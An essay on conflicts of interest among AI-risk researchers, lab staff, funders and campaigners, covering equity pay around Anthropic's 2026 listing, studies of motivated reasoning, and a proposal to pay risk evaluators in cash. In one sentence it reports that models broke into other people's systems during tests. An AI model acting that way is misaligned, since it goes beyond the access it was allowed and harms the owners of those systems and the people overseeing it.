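# Conflicts of interest among people working on AI risk, and the value of independent criticism of AI labs

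## What is a conflict of interest, and who has one in the debate over AI risk?

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will do harm on a very large scale, through misuse, through accident, or because its makers lose control of it. The most capable general models come from a few companies known as frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Few outsiders can check how dangerous those models are, so legislators, reporters and the public rely on people who study the subject. Many of these people work for a lab, own shares in one, depend on grants from someone with ties to one, or have friends or spouses who work there. Others earn their income or reputation by warning against the labs or by playing down the warnings. The term for this problem, conflict of interest, comes from medicine, law and public office, which have long had to deal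 with experts in such positions.

### The definition

Much of the literature starts from a definition by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), he described a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". The primary interest is what a person's role obliges them to protect, such as a patient's health or the soundness of a study. The secondary interest is anything else they stand to gain or lose. Money is the usual example, but *Conflict of interest in Health Technology Assessment decisions*, on French rulings about which treatments to reimburse, also counts the desire for advancement or to favour family and friends. Thompson thought that rules concentrate on money because it is easier to establish objectively, not because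 it does more damage than other secondary interests.

A secondary interest is usually respectable in itself. *The juggling act of pharmacists in Sweden* applies Thompson's definition to pharmacists, who owe their customers sound health advice and also work in retail. Few people would think it wrong for a pharmacist to want the shop to do well. A safety researcher at an AI company is in much the same position.

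According to the philosopher Michael Davis, a person has a conflict of interest when someone else relies on their judgement and they have an interest that tends to make that judgement less reliable. Such an interest has little effect on work that a clerk could do from a rulebook. Estimating the danger of a new AI model depends heavily on judgement, because there is no agreed procedure for turning test results into a probability of catastrophe, and two competent people can disagree about the same results.

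Thompson's definition says that judgement "tends to be" unduly influenced, while MacKenzie and Cronstein (2006), in *Conflict of Interest*, give nearly the same sentence but write "is". On their wording, a conflict exists only once judgement has gone wrong, so an observer would have to prove bias before mentioning the conflict. Thompson's wording lets the observer identify a conflict from the person's position alone. The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, also defined a conflict by the risk it creates, and *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* states that a conflict can therefore exist without any particular behaviour having occurred.

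That is why naming a conflict accuses nobody. A judge who owns shares in a company and steps aside from its lawsuit confesses to nothing; she might well have ruled fairly. Anyone can verify the shareholding, while hardly anyone, perhaps including the judge, could verify the fairness. Dishonesty is a further matter again. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* separates deliberate misconduct from unintentional bias and regards the unintentional kind as potentially the more serious threat, because those who have it do not know that their behaviour has changed. (How that happens in honest people is a question for psychology.)

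Disagreement is also different from a conflict of interest, and arguments about AI confuse the two especially often. In *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, Bero and Grundy object to treating every commitment or background as a conflict, since training, favourite topics and opinions are all part of a researcher's job. They reserve the term for people whose judgement others rely on, and for cases where one interest has a clear claim to priority over another. By that standard, believing that advanced AI may kill everyone is not a conflict, and neither is finding the idea silly, even if the belief is badly wrong. However, someone who would lose a salary or grant by changing their mind has a secondary interest in the full sense.

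Conflicts of interest also vary in severity. The Institute of Medicine's criteria, as reported in *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, judge severity by the likelihood of undue influence and the seriousness of the possible harm. Likelihood rises with the value of the secondary interest, the extent of the relationship and the person's discretion. *Position statement on the role of healthcare professionals, patient organizations and industry* singles out shares and share options in a drug company as a great risk, and treats large advisory fees as riskier than small honoraria. By the Institute's criteria, a senior AI safety researcher with a large shareholding and wide discretion would rank near the top in severity, and a professor who once accepted travel expenses from a lab would rank near the bottom.

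### The people involved

Lab leaders decide what to build and when to release it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, explains that it must therefore balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of those its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Anthropic has tried to remove the financial interest from the people who choose most of its directors by giving that power to a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees it intends to be "financially disinterested". However, the seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally.

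The safety staff work under the leaders. They test models for dangerous abilities and look for ways to control them. Third-party evaluators do some of the same testing from outside the labs. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives (*Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*), while Epoch AI, which tracks the technology's progress, accepts money from large labs.

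Much of the funding for AI safety work comes from Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, whose biggest donor is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Campaigners compete for the same money. Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of refusing her group funds "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She wanted the grant, so she has a secondary interest in how people see the refusal, which is a reason to check her accusation rather than dismiss it.

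Journalists have these ties too. Transformer, which reported them, disclosed in the same article that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder. Academics have an interest in recognition, promotion and winning funding, all of which MacKenzie and Cronstein list as interests of physicians and researchers. Officials owe a duty to the public but may also hope for a bigger budget or a later job in the industry they oversee. Concern about officials' conflicts of interest dates back at least to the seventeenth century, when Louis XIV's minister Colbert barred churchmen and members of parliament from any activity in the jurisdictions that governed waters and forests.

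### How labs pay their people

Frontier labs typically pay employees a salary plus equity, whose value rises and falls with the company's. One common form of equity is the stock option, a right to buy a share later at a price fixed when the option is granted. Anthropic options granted through 2023 and still outstanding at the end of that year had an average fixed price of 52 cents, according to *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* in The Business Times. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83. At that price, ten thousand of those options were worth about $825,000 before tax. The other common form, the restricted stock unit, is a promise to give an employee shares once the employee has met certain conditions.

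Staff equity vests, meaning it becomes theirs in instalments as they stay, and someone who leaves early normally forfeits the unvested part. At the end of September 2026, holders of Anthropic options had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested. The remaining $46 billion or so depended largely on people keeping their jobs. Anthropic also gave equity to administrative staff, so the financial interest extends well beyond researchers. Anthropic has not published individual holdings for its staff at large, and outside estimates vary. The research firm Sacra estimated that roughly 2,800 current and former staff had at least $1 million in vested equity, while Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* cites a share marketplace's estimate that about 5,100 employees hold more than $1 million. Part of the gap may be because Sacra counted only vested equity.

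While a company stays private, employees can't easily turn this wealth into cash, because there is no public market for the shares and the company largely controls when staff can sell. They usually sell through a tender offer, an organised sale in which buyers purchase employees' shares at a set price. Anthropic opened one in February 2026, less than two weeks after a funding round valued it at $380 billion, and let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion worth of shares. IBTimes UK, in *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, reports from the company's filing that a tender offer closed in April with about 180 million shares sold at $25.91 each, or about $4.66 billion in all. This was probably the February offer, though IBTimes UK does not connect the two.

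Liquidity, the ease of turning shares into cash, affects the size of the conflict. An employee whose whole fortune is in shares she cannot sell has a large financial stake in the lab's reputation. That stake shrinks once she has sold and put the money elsewhere. But staff do not always sell when they can. Transformer reported that would-be buyers were struggling to find Anthropic employees willing to sell. Judging by these prices, employees who kept their shares did well, since the April price was less than a third of what the public paid in November.

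Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion. A listing normally comes with a lock-up, a period in which existing holders agree not to sell. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the lock-up lasts up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 for the co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5% of the company. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and may sell up to another 35% after Anthropic publishes its 2026 annual results. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, to sell more than that, most employees must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, for many of them 60 days ahead.

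The trading plans are meant to prevent insider dealing, and they probably do that well, but they also mean that an employee who sees an alarming test result on Monday cannot sell on Tuesday. Her money stays exposed to the share price while she may be deciding whether to speak up. The exposure can be large. Each co-founder held roughly 232 to 245 million shares before the listing, according to Vedomosti's *Anthropic идет на биржу* (2026). The stock opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), so a founder with 230 million shares lost more than $5 billion on paper in two days.

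OpenAI has not listed, so it has no lock-up, and its staff can still sell shares only when the company permits it. It ruled out a 2026 listing in September, and by 1 December it had moved its plans to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta hold shares in parent companies that have traded for years and have large businesses besides AI. Google also owns about 14% of Anthropic (Dina, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, 2026), so a DeepMind researcher with Google stock has a small stake in a rival's success.

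### Which way the interests pull

Money from AI labs should often encourage people to play risk down, but not always. Fear can bring regulation, delay and lost customers, all of which can hurt a share price. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's prospectus showed this incentive at work. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complained that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. But companies also have a reason to disclose risks in a prospectus, since American securities law exposes them to lawsuits if they leave out a material one. Vedomosti found that Anthropic's prospectus warned about models that had broken into other people's systems during tests.

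Lab leaders have reasons to sound alarmed. Calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and strict rules may burden smaller rivals more. But *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) notes that two months before the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down. Amodei had billions at stake and a slowdown might well cost him money, so a large holding does not determine what its owner will say. The essay would be stronger evidence of disinterest if Anthropic had offered to slow down alone. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but wants the other measures to bind every company. A slowdown that binds every company costs a leading one much less than slowing down alone.

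People outside the labs can have conflicts of interest too. A campaign group that raises money by warning about AI would lose donors if the danger shrank, and an academic known for calling the danger a fantasy would be embarrassed if it grew. The directions in the table are based on what someone in each role stands to gain or lose. A particular person may resist that influence or have no such interest.

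| Role | Secondary interest | Direction of the pull |
|---|---|---|
| Lab leaders | Shares, control of the company, position against rivals | Down, to reassure customers, investors and regulators; up, where a warning advertises the product or supports rules that bind rivals |
| Lab safety staff | Salary, unvested equity, regard of colleagues | Down on their own lab's models; up on the need for safety research |
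| Third-party evaluators | Access to models, funding, future work | Down on the lab that grants access; up on the need for testing |
| Funders | Reputation of past grants, donors' holdings, social ties | Up on the importance of the cause; down on labs they are close to |
| Campaigners | Donations, members, attention | Up |
| Academics | Grants, promotion, a name for holding a certain view | Up or down, depending on the view |
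| Officials | Budget and powers; a later job in industry | Up for budget and powers; down for the job |
| Journalists | Readers, access to sources, grants | Up for readers; down for access; either way for grants |

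## How does an interest bend the judgement of people who mean to be honest?

People with a stake in a question seldom need to lie to reach the answer they want. They can do so by motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in favour of the conclusion they prefer, usually without noticing. Answering a hard question takes many small choices that an honest person could make either way. Wanting a particular answer can change the result by influencing only some of those choices, and each will still look reasonable to the person who made it.

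### From the question to the report

Researchers have studied this most closely in medicine, where companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. A large review of such trials, as reported by Medical Xpress (2017), listed the points at which a sponsor can affect a study: how researchers frame the question, how they design and conduct the study, how they analyse the data, which results they report, and what "spin" they put on the conclusions. An AI company that tests its own model goes through much the same sequence. Suppose a researcher there has to find out whether a new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. She owns shares, likes her colleagues and hopes the launch will go ahead.

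She begins by choosing a question. She could ask whether the model gives an amateur instructions that work from start to finish, or whether it makes the job noticeably easier than a search engine does. Both questions are sensible, but the first is much more likely to get a reassuring answer. Drug researchers make a similar choice when they pick a comparator, the treatment they test the new one against. Almost any drug looks good against a weak comparator, and *Negative pressure wound therapy*, a review of a wound treatment, mentions badly chosen comparators among the problems linked to industry sponsorship.

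Then she has to decide when to stop looking. If the model fails her test, she may record it as harmless and move on, although a better prompt or a hundred more attempts might have got it to succeed. If it passes, she may check whether the test was faulty. Checking is good practice, but checking only the results she dislikes biases her findings, because she then requires stronger evidence for bad news than for good news.

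An experiment by Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), shows how people's standards for evidence can shift depending on whether they like the result. They gave 20 pairs of Stanford students a sham test of social intelligence, then told one randomly chosen student in each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the pairs, the student with the good score rated the test as more valid than their partner did. On a seven-point scale, the successful students in those pairs gave it an average of 4.53 and the unsuccessful ones 2.13. These averages overstate the effect somewhat, since they leave out the five pairs that did not show it. The scores were fictitious, so the students who "failed" had no better grounds for doubting the test than their partners had.

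Most real results are mixed, and people's wishes can sway their judgement most when the evidence is mixed. If a model answers every dangerous question perfectly, someone who wants to call it safe has little evidence to cite. If it answers six out of ten, with some errors that an expert would spot and an amateur might not, she can honestly read the result either way. More information may not help, because a longer document gives both sides more to quote. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, had people negotiate in a simulated labour dispute and found that extra background information made each side's idea of a fair outcome more self-serving. (This is the psychologist Leigh Thompson, not the philosopher Dennis Thompson.)

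Finally, she writes her report and leaves out the test she decided was faulty. Readers have no way to check what is missing. If each of five such choices lowers her estimate of the danger by a fifth, her final estimate is about a third of what it would otherwise have been. She could report a risk of 1% instead of 3% without writing anything she believes to be false.

### One lawsuit read from two sides

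People on opposite sides of a dispute usually know different things, so their disagreement alone does not prove that either is biased. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, removed that difference by giving both sides the same evidence. They paired up 98 business students and randomly made one of each pair the plaintiff and the other the defendant in a $100,000 suit over a motorcycle accident. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and knew that the other had read them too. Before negotiating, each student guessed what a judge had awarded on the basis of those pages, with a reward for coming close. The judge had awarded $30,560. In the 26 pairs that received no special instructions, the plaintiffs guessed on average $21,783 more than the defendants.

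The students had good reason to guess accurately, and their guesses could not change what the judge had already decided, but they had read the case as advocates. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor 2006), a set of lecture notes, describes an earlier version of the experiment that tested whether it matters when people learn their role. Some participants learned their role before reading the case, and others only after they had read it and written down their guesses. The researchers expected people to find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate they had already made. Those who knew their role first did settle less often. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein 1997) reviewed this and related experiments and concluded that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. If that is right, what a researcher wrote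 about AI risk before she had any stake in a lab deserves more weight than what she concluded afterwards, unless she learned something important in between.

In the 1997 experiment, Babcock and colleagues asked another 23 pairs to list the weaknesses of their own case before guessing. The gap fell to $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. In earlier work they had only told people about the bias, which had no effect. Those people expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. So the students could see the other side's arguments, but did not look for them until asked.

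In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) later repeated the version with early and late roles in a computer laboratory. Participants who learned their role early again settled less often, but the difference was substantially smaller than in the original. A Bayesian analysis, which measured how far the new data should shift belief between the original effect and no effect, moved most of the weight to no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call their replication successful. That seems a little generous, though they also found that self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for all of the effect that did appear. The original finding seems more reliable about the direction of the effect than about its size.

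Evidence from outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a field study comparing the districts that Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards each treated as relevant when arguing about pay. Autor points out that negotiators may choose these comparisons strategically, without believing in them, and that other differences between districts could explain the results.

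### Auditors and paid advisers

Auditors are closer than students playing litigants to the people who judge AI models, because they have a professional duty to be impartial and review a company's account of itself on behalf of outsiders. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms five problems that had no clear answer under the accounting rules. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half read that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second group 21%.

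These auditors' pay did not depend on their answers, and they never met a client. They also had reasons to be careful, because the consent form mentioned auditor independence and bias, and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice. Even so, a line of text about who had hired them seems to have changed some of their decisions. The evidence is modest, because the difference was only just statistically significant by the usual standard, and Moore and colleagues report that a second measure, the auditors' own valuations, did not meet that standard.

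Their next experiment offered people money to be impartial. They recruited 112 people, mostly young adults, and put them in groups of four: a buyer and a seller of a fictitious company, each with an adviser. The advisers advised their clients, then privately wrote down what they thought the company was worth. They earned an extra $3 if this figure came within $3 million of the $14 million estimated by a panel of professors. The sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers knew that their role had affected them but badly underestimated how much. Together, the two groups attributed only about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap to their roles.

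Some advisers received a fixed fee, some a payment that depended on the sale price, and some a small fee with the prospect of more if the client was pleased. The type of pay made no significant difference to their private estimates, but what they told their clients did vary. Those hoping for future business endorsed the client's valuation outright in only 17% of cases, compared with about half in the other groups, and most of the changes they suggested pushed the figure further in the client's favour. In a third experiment, Moore and colleagues varied how well adviser and client knew each other, and again found no significant effect on private estimates.

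The results suggest that answering to someone with a known preference matters more than money does. That may be true, but the experiment is too small to establish it. It divided 56 advisers between two roles and three kinds of pay, leaving about nine people in each group, so it could have detected only a very large effect of pay. It also used payments of a few dollars and a few minutes' conversation about hobbies, so it provides little evidence about the effects of shares worth millions, a marriage or an old friendship.

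Another objection is that the advisers had already given partisan advice and may have repeated it in private to seem consistent. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that working professionals would feel the same pressure more strongly. It hardly matters here which explanation is right, because a lab employee who has defended her company in public for three years also has a record to be consistent with.

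### Why looking inward does not help

People see bias much more readily in others than in themselves, a tendency called the bias blind spot. Pronin (2007) attributes it to two main sources. The first is that people rely heavily on introspection to judge whether they are biased, although bias mostly works outside consciousness. Someone who suspects that her shares swayed her reading of test results will usually try to remember what she was thinking, and she probably wasn't thinking about the shares, even if they did sway her. The second source is the conviction that one simply sees things as they are, which implies that anyone who sees them differently must be biased.

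Pronin, Lin and Ross first measured the blind spot with surveys. They described eight well-known biases to 24 Stanford students, including the tendency to let self-interest colour one's idea of the greater good. On a nine-point scale, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 and that of the average American at 6.75. Stanford students might think they reason better than the average American, so the next year's class compared themselves with their classmates instead. They still rated themselves as less susceptible, at 5.05 against 5.85, though the gap was smaller. The students did not claim to be less prone than their classmates to procrastination, nerves before a speech or overoptimistic deadlines, all of which people eventually notice in themselves.

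This suggests that people deny the biases they cannot observe, and a survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport showed a similar pattern. But the biases that are hard to notice also tend to be embarrassing, and people may deny them for that reason. Pronin and colleagues could not fully separate the two explanations and think that they reinforce each other.

In another study, the same researchers asked 91 students to compare themselves with their peers on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. The researchers told them that most people do this and asked them to reconsider. Only 24% of the 79 accepted that they had rated themselves too highly, while 13% thought they had rated themselves too low. Any one of the 79 might have been right to insist, since some of them must have been better than average, but they could not all have been right.

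The same problem arises when a researcher says that she has thought hard about her shares in an AI company and is sure they do not influence her. She may be describing her experience accurately, but her statement is still weak evidence about her judgement. Professional training does not seem to cure the problem either. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts compromise professionals who remain unaware of how far they have gone. According to Carnegie Mellon University, George Loewenstein and colleagues began their research after hearing objections to a hospital's conflict of interest policy and wondering whether those objections would sound ridiculous coming from a different field. They found motivated bias, which was even stronger among financial planners.

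### Industry money and drug studies

Medicine offers evidence from real work with large sums at stake. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. It is a Cochrane review, a systematic summary of medical research by an international network known for strict methods. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, it included 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials.

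A review by Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies reported results favourable to the product 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), according to posts about the review collected by Altmetric, which tracks discussion of research. At that ratio, if 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The review also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies (a ratio of 0.83), though only six papers had looked at this. Someone who reads only the conclusions of a sponsored paper therefore runs an extra risk of being misled.

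The checklists that reviewers use to assess a trial's methods did not explain the difference. A trial can randomise its patients correctly, hide from doctors who is getting which drug, and still compare the drug with a weak alternative. Similarly, an AI lab's testing can be technically competent and still be tilted in the lab's favour. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, complained to Medical Xpress that no standard tool for assessing bias took industry sponsorship into account.

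The review is better evidence on how often sponsored studies reach favourable results than on how much they exaggerate benefits. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that 19 papers had examined the size of the reported benefits, but that their results were too varied in form to combine.

Lundh and colleagues also stopped searching in 2015. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* gives newer figures for 409 heavily cited trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 92.1% of trials funded only by industry, compared with about 80% of those that also had other funders. Highly cited trials are an unusual group, though, since doctors may cite favourable results more often.

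Some reviews find no significant link between funding and conclusions. One is *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, which covered 67 trials of probiotics and similar ingredients in infant formula. Of these, 32 of the 40 industry-sponsored trials (80%) and 7 of the 11 independently funded trials (64%) were positive. With only 11 independently funded trials, the review could easily have missed a real difference of the size that Lundh and colleagues found.

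Even a reliable gap between sponsored and independent trials could arise without biased judgement. A company that has studied a drug for years may pay for a large trial only when it has good reason to expect success. Its trials would then come out better than average even if everyone involved were impartial.

### Selection and influence

The same difficulty arises when members of an organisation agree. Suppose that nine out of ten safety researchers at a lab believe the lab is making the world safer. Working there may have changed their minds, through their pay, their friendships or the daily habit of defending the company (influence), or they may have applied and been hired because they already believed it (selection). Departures add to this selection, because people who lose faith in the lab tend to leave, and a survey of current staff will miss them.

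Selection limits what an outsider can learn from agreement among a lab's employees, even though it doesn't make anyone's reasoning worse. If a lab hires only people who think that building advanced AI is the right way to make it safe, a hundred employees who say so are hardly a hundred independent opinions. The outsider learns that a hundred people hold this view, but not how many others looked at the same evidence and decided against joining.

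A survey comparing staff with outsiders cannot separate the two explanations. A better study would question the same people before and after they join. Because opinions about AI also change with the news, the study would need a comparison group, ideally people who turned down an offer or narrowly missed getting one. Those who narrowly missed are especially useful because they wanted the job too.

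Even a clear change in someone's views after joining a lab would not prove that an interest had caused it. New employees see unpublished models and test results, which may give them good reasons to change their minds. To isolate the effect of an interest, researchers would have to compare people who had the same information but different stakes, such as members of one team whose share grants differed because they joined in different months.

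Random assignment is the cleanest way to rule out selection. Moore and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to work for either the company or the investor, so the auditors' earlier opinions could not explain the difference between the groups. A field experiment in Gujarat, discussed later with other safeguards, changed how real auditors were chosen and paid. Researchers won't be assigned to AI labs at random, but an experiment could give safety researchers the same test results and randomly vary whether they were attributed to a model from the researchers' own lab or a competitor's. If researchers judged the results more leniently when they were attributed to their own lab, selection could not explain the difference.

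### How far the evidence carries over to AI risk

The conditions that encouraged bias in these studies are common in AI. Moore and colleagues chose accounting problems without a clear answer, and hardly any question about catastrophic risk has one. Their auditors also had to accept or reject accounts the company had drawn up, much as an outside reviewer may have to decide whether a lab's own argument for a model's safety is good enough. The researchers suspected that people would be less objective when they only had to approve someone else's figures, so they had half of the auditors make their own valuation first. This made no significant difference. Working out their own answer before reading the lab's may therefore protect AI evaluators from bias less than they would expect.

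People working on AI have fewer chances to learn about their own bias from experience than people in most professions. Babcock and colleagues argue that a litigant would discover hers only by going to trial repeatedly and doing worse than she expected, and that even then she might blame the judges. Someone who estimates the chance that AI will cause human extinction gets no such repeated feedback. Decades may pass without an answer, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to check the estimate. Some narrower claims are easier to check, such as whether a model will break into other people's systems during a test. The answer can become clear within months, and a researcher's record on such questions is some guide to her judgement on the larger ones.

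A more important difference is that AI researchers would be among the victims of a disaster. A statistician at a drug company may never take the drug, while a researcher who helps to release a model that kills everyone dies too, with her family. This makes deliberate deception less plausible, because few executives would knowingly hide a serious threat to their own children in return for a higher share price. It protects less well against motivated reasoning, because the fate of the world depends very little on what any one employee believes, while her job, friendships and peace of mind depend on it much more. Moore and colleagues argue that immediate and certain incentives influence judgement more than distant and uncertain ones, and for most employees the salary is immediate and the catastrophe uncertain. Fear of a catastrophe can also make people want to believe that they are safe.

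The ratio of 1.27 from drug studies should not be used to discount a lab's safety claims by 27%. Drug trials follow a common format and exist in thousands, with independent ones for comparison, whereas labs test different models in different ways and control much of the access. The stakes in the laboratory experiments were too small to show how a fortune in shares affects a person's judgement. But the experiments apply to more people than lab employees. The researchers assigned plaintiffs and defendants at random, and neither role came with a reputation for honesty. A campaigner who has spent years arguing that the labs are reckless also reads the next test report as an advocate, and will probably find the bias just as hard to notice.

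## Does owning shares in a lab bias the people who judge its risks?

The experiments on biased judgement used payments of a few dollars. Many of the people who decide whether a new AI model is safe enough to release own shares worth millions, and those shares may lose value if they decide it isn't. There seems to be no published study of how such holdings affect their judgement. There is only a public argument about incentives, which some of these employees have joined, and a short record of occasions when caution was expensive for a lab.

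### The proposal to pay evaluators in cash

In 2024 Adam Scholl, who writes about AI safety, proposed that labs use cash instead of equity to pay their risk evaluators, meaning staff whose job includes sounding the alarm. He argued that nearly all of them stood to lose huge sums if they did so, because the company's value would probably fall if it stopped building and releasing models. Job listings at the time suggested that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all offered equity to safety staff. Evaluators paid in cash would still depend on the company's goodwill to keep their jobs, but a delayed launch would no longer reduce the value of their past earnings.

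One reply to Scholl raised the objection that equity makes an alarm more believable. An evaluator who owns shares and still calls for a halt is giving up money, and colleagues can take her seriously because an insincere person would be unlikely to give up so much. (Jacob Coxon's warnings gained credibility in a similar way when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 before his equity had vested.) The reply called this argument the strongest objection its writer knew of, but still favoured cash over equity.

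Another participant disagreed with the objection, arguing that a lab should decide in advance what it will do at each level of risk, and then give an evaluator's estimate the same weight whether or not she lost anything by giving it. The objector agreed in principle but did not expect any lab to work that well.

If owning shares makes people reluctant to object, their approvals also become less reassuring, though their objections become more convincing. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous. An evaluator with a cash salary objects to 80% of the dangerous models and, by mistake, to 20% of the safe ones. Her colleague with shares wants stronger evidence before objecting, so he objects to 50% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. When he objects to a model, the chance that it is dangerous is 53%, compared with 31% when she objects. When he approves a model, the chance is 5.5%, compared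 with 2.7% when she approves. These rates are invented, but the pattern is general. Outsiders rely on approvals more often than on objections, because labs release most of the models they announce, and for that purpose the evaluator without shares is more useful.

A shareholder's warning is also more credible to her colleagues than to the public. When an evaluator calls for a delay, her colleagues know it will hurt her shares as much as theirs. The public can't easily tell what is good for the company, and a shareholder's warning looks like marketing to the many people who already believe that labs talk about extinction to advertise their products.

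The same reply to Scholl raised a second objection, about loyalty. If evaluators have the same contracts as everyone else, other employees will see them as colleagues and may accept a costly decision from them. Evaluators on special terms could look like agents of a rival "AI safety" tribe. The objection has some merit, because an accurate warning is useless if the company ignores it. But loyalty also affects the evaluator, and years of working with people create a much stronger tie than the line of text that seemed to sway the auditors in the experiment by Moore and colleagues.

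The third objection was that replacing equity with cash would cost too much. One participant estimated that the large labs paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, so paying a thousand of them entirely in cash would cost roughly another $600 million a year. Scholl's proposal covers far fewer people. At the same rates, paying a hundred evaluators entirely in cash would cost about another $60 million a year. Anthropic had more than 2,000 times that amount, $131.8 billion, in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to The Tech Portal.

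The evaluators themselves could lose more. Someone who took $1 million in cash in April instead of Anthropic shares at the tender-offer price had missed a gain of about $2.2 million by the November listing. A lab could offer evaluators extra cash to make up for this, but it would have to guess the future share price. If it guessed too low, ambitious people would have a reason to avoid the job.

Paying an Anthropic evaluator only in cash no longer keeps her from owning the company's shares, since she can buy them on the stock market. The lab would also have to forbid her to hold them. Even then, she might own a small stake through an index fund, because Anthropic could qualify for the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, according to The Tech Portal. Scholl has said that people with influence over risk assessment would ideally sell their other AI-related investments too, though he accepts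 that this is difficult. He is more concerned about shares in their employer, because they can affect the value of those shares much more.

The lab would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator. Christopher Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, leads the company's interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, he kept about 239.5 million shares after the listing, worth $19.9 billion at the listing price. A rule that covered junior testers but not people in his position would miss most of the value of evaluators' shares.

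Anthropic applies something like Scholl's principle to the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the directors they elect can own shares. Financial Express found that Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, had 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the listing price. According to one Anthropic employee, the trustees receive reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before the company releases it. The trustees, who have no stake in the company, therefore see evidence that people with equity have usually gathered and written up.

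### What one person stands to lose

The expected financial loss to a shareholder who urges caution is roughly p × d × E, where p is the chance that her advice decides the outcome, d is the fraction by which the share price would then fall, and E is the value of her shares. For example, a researcher might hold $5 million in shares and think that her objection has a 1% chance of stopping a launch, and that stopping it would lower the share price by 10%. Her expected loss would be 0.01 × 0.10 × $5 million, or $5,000.

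The table's inputs are illustrative, except for the last two holdings. Those are based on the 237.3 million shares that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept after the listing, according to Financial Express, valued at $83 each. The founder's stake earlier in the table is 1.8% of $380 billion, Anthropic's valuation in February 2026.

| Person | p | d | E | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
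| Researcher, one voice among many | 1% | 10% | $5 million | $5,000 |
| Evaluator whose approval the launch needs | 30% | 10% | $5 million | $150,000 |
| Co-founder, February 2026 valuation | 50% | 10% | $6.84 billion | $342 million |
| The same, after giving away 80% | 50% | 10% | $1.37 billion | $68 million |
| Co-founder, November 2026 listing price | 50% | 10% | $19.7 billion | $985 million |
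| The same, after giving away 80% | 50% | 10% | $3.94 billion | $197 million |

The second row supports Scholl's decision to focus on evaluators. They may own no more than their colleagues, but their judgments have more influence, which multiplies their expected loss. The founder's expected loss nearly triples between February and November only because investors paid more for the shares, and the evidence about the danger could have stayed the same.

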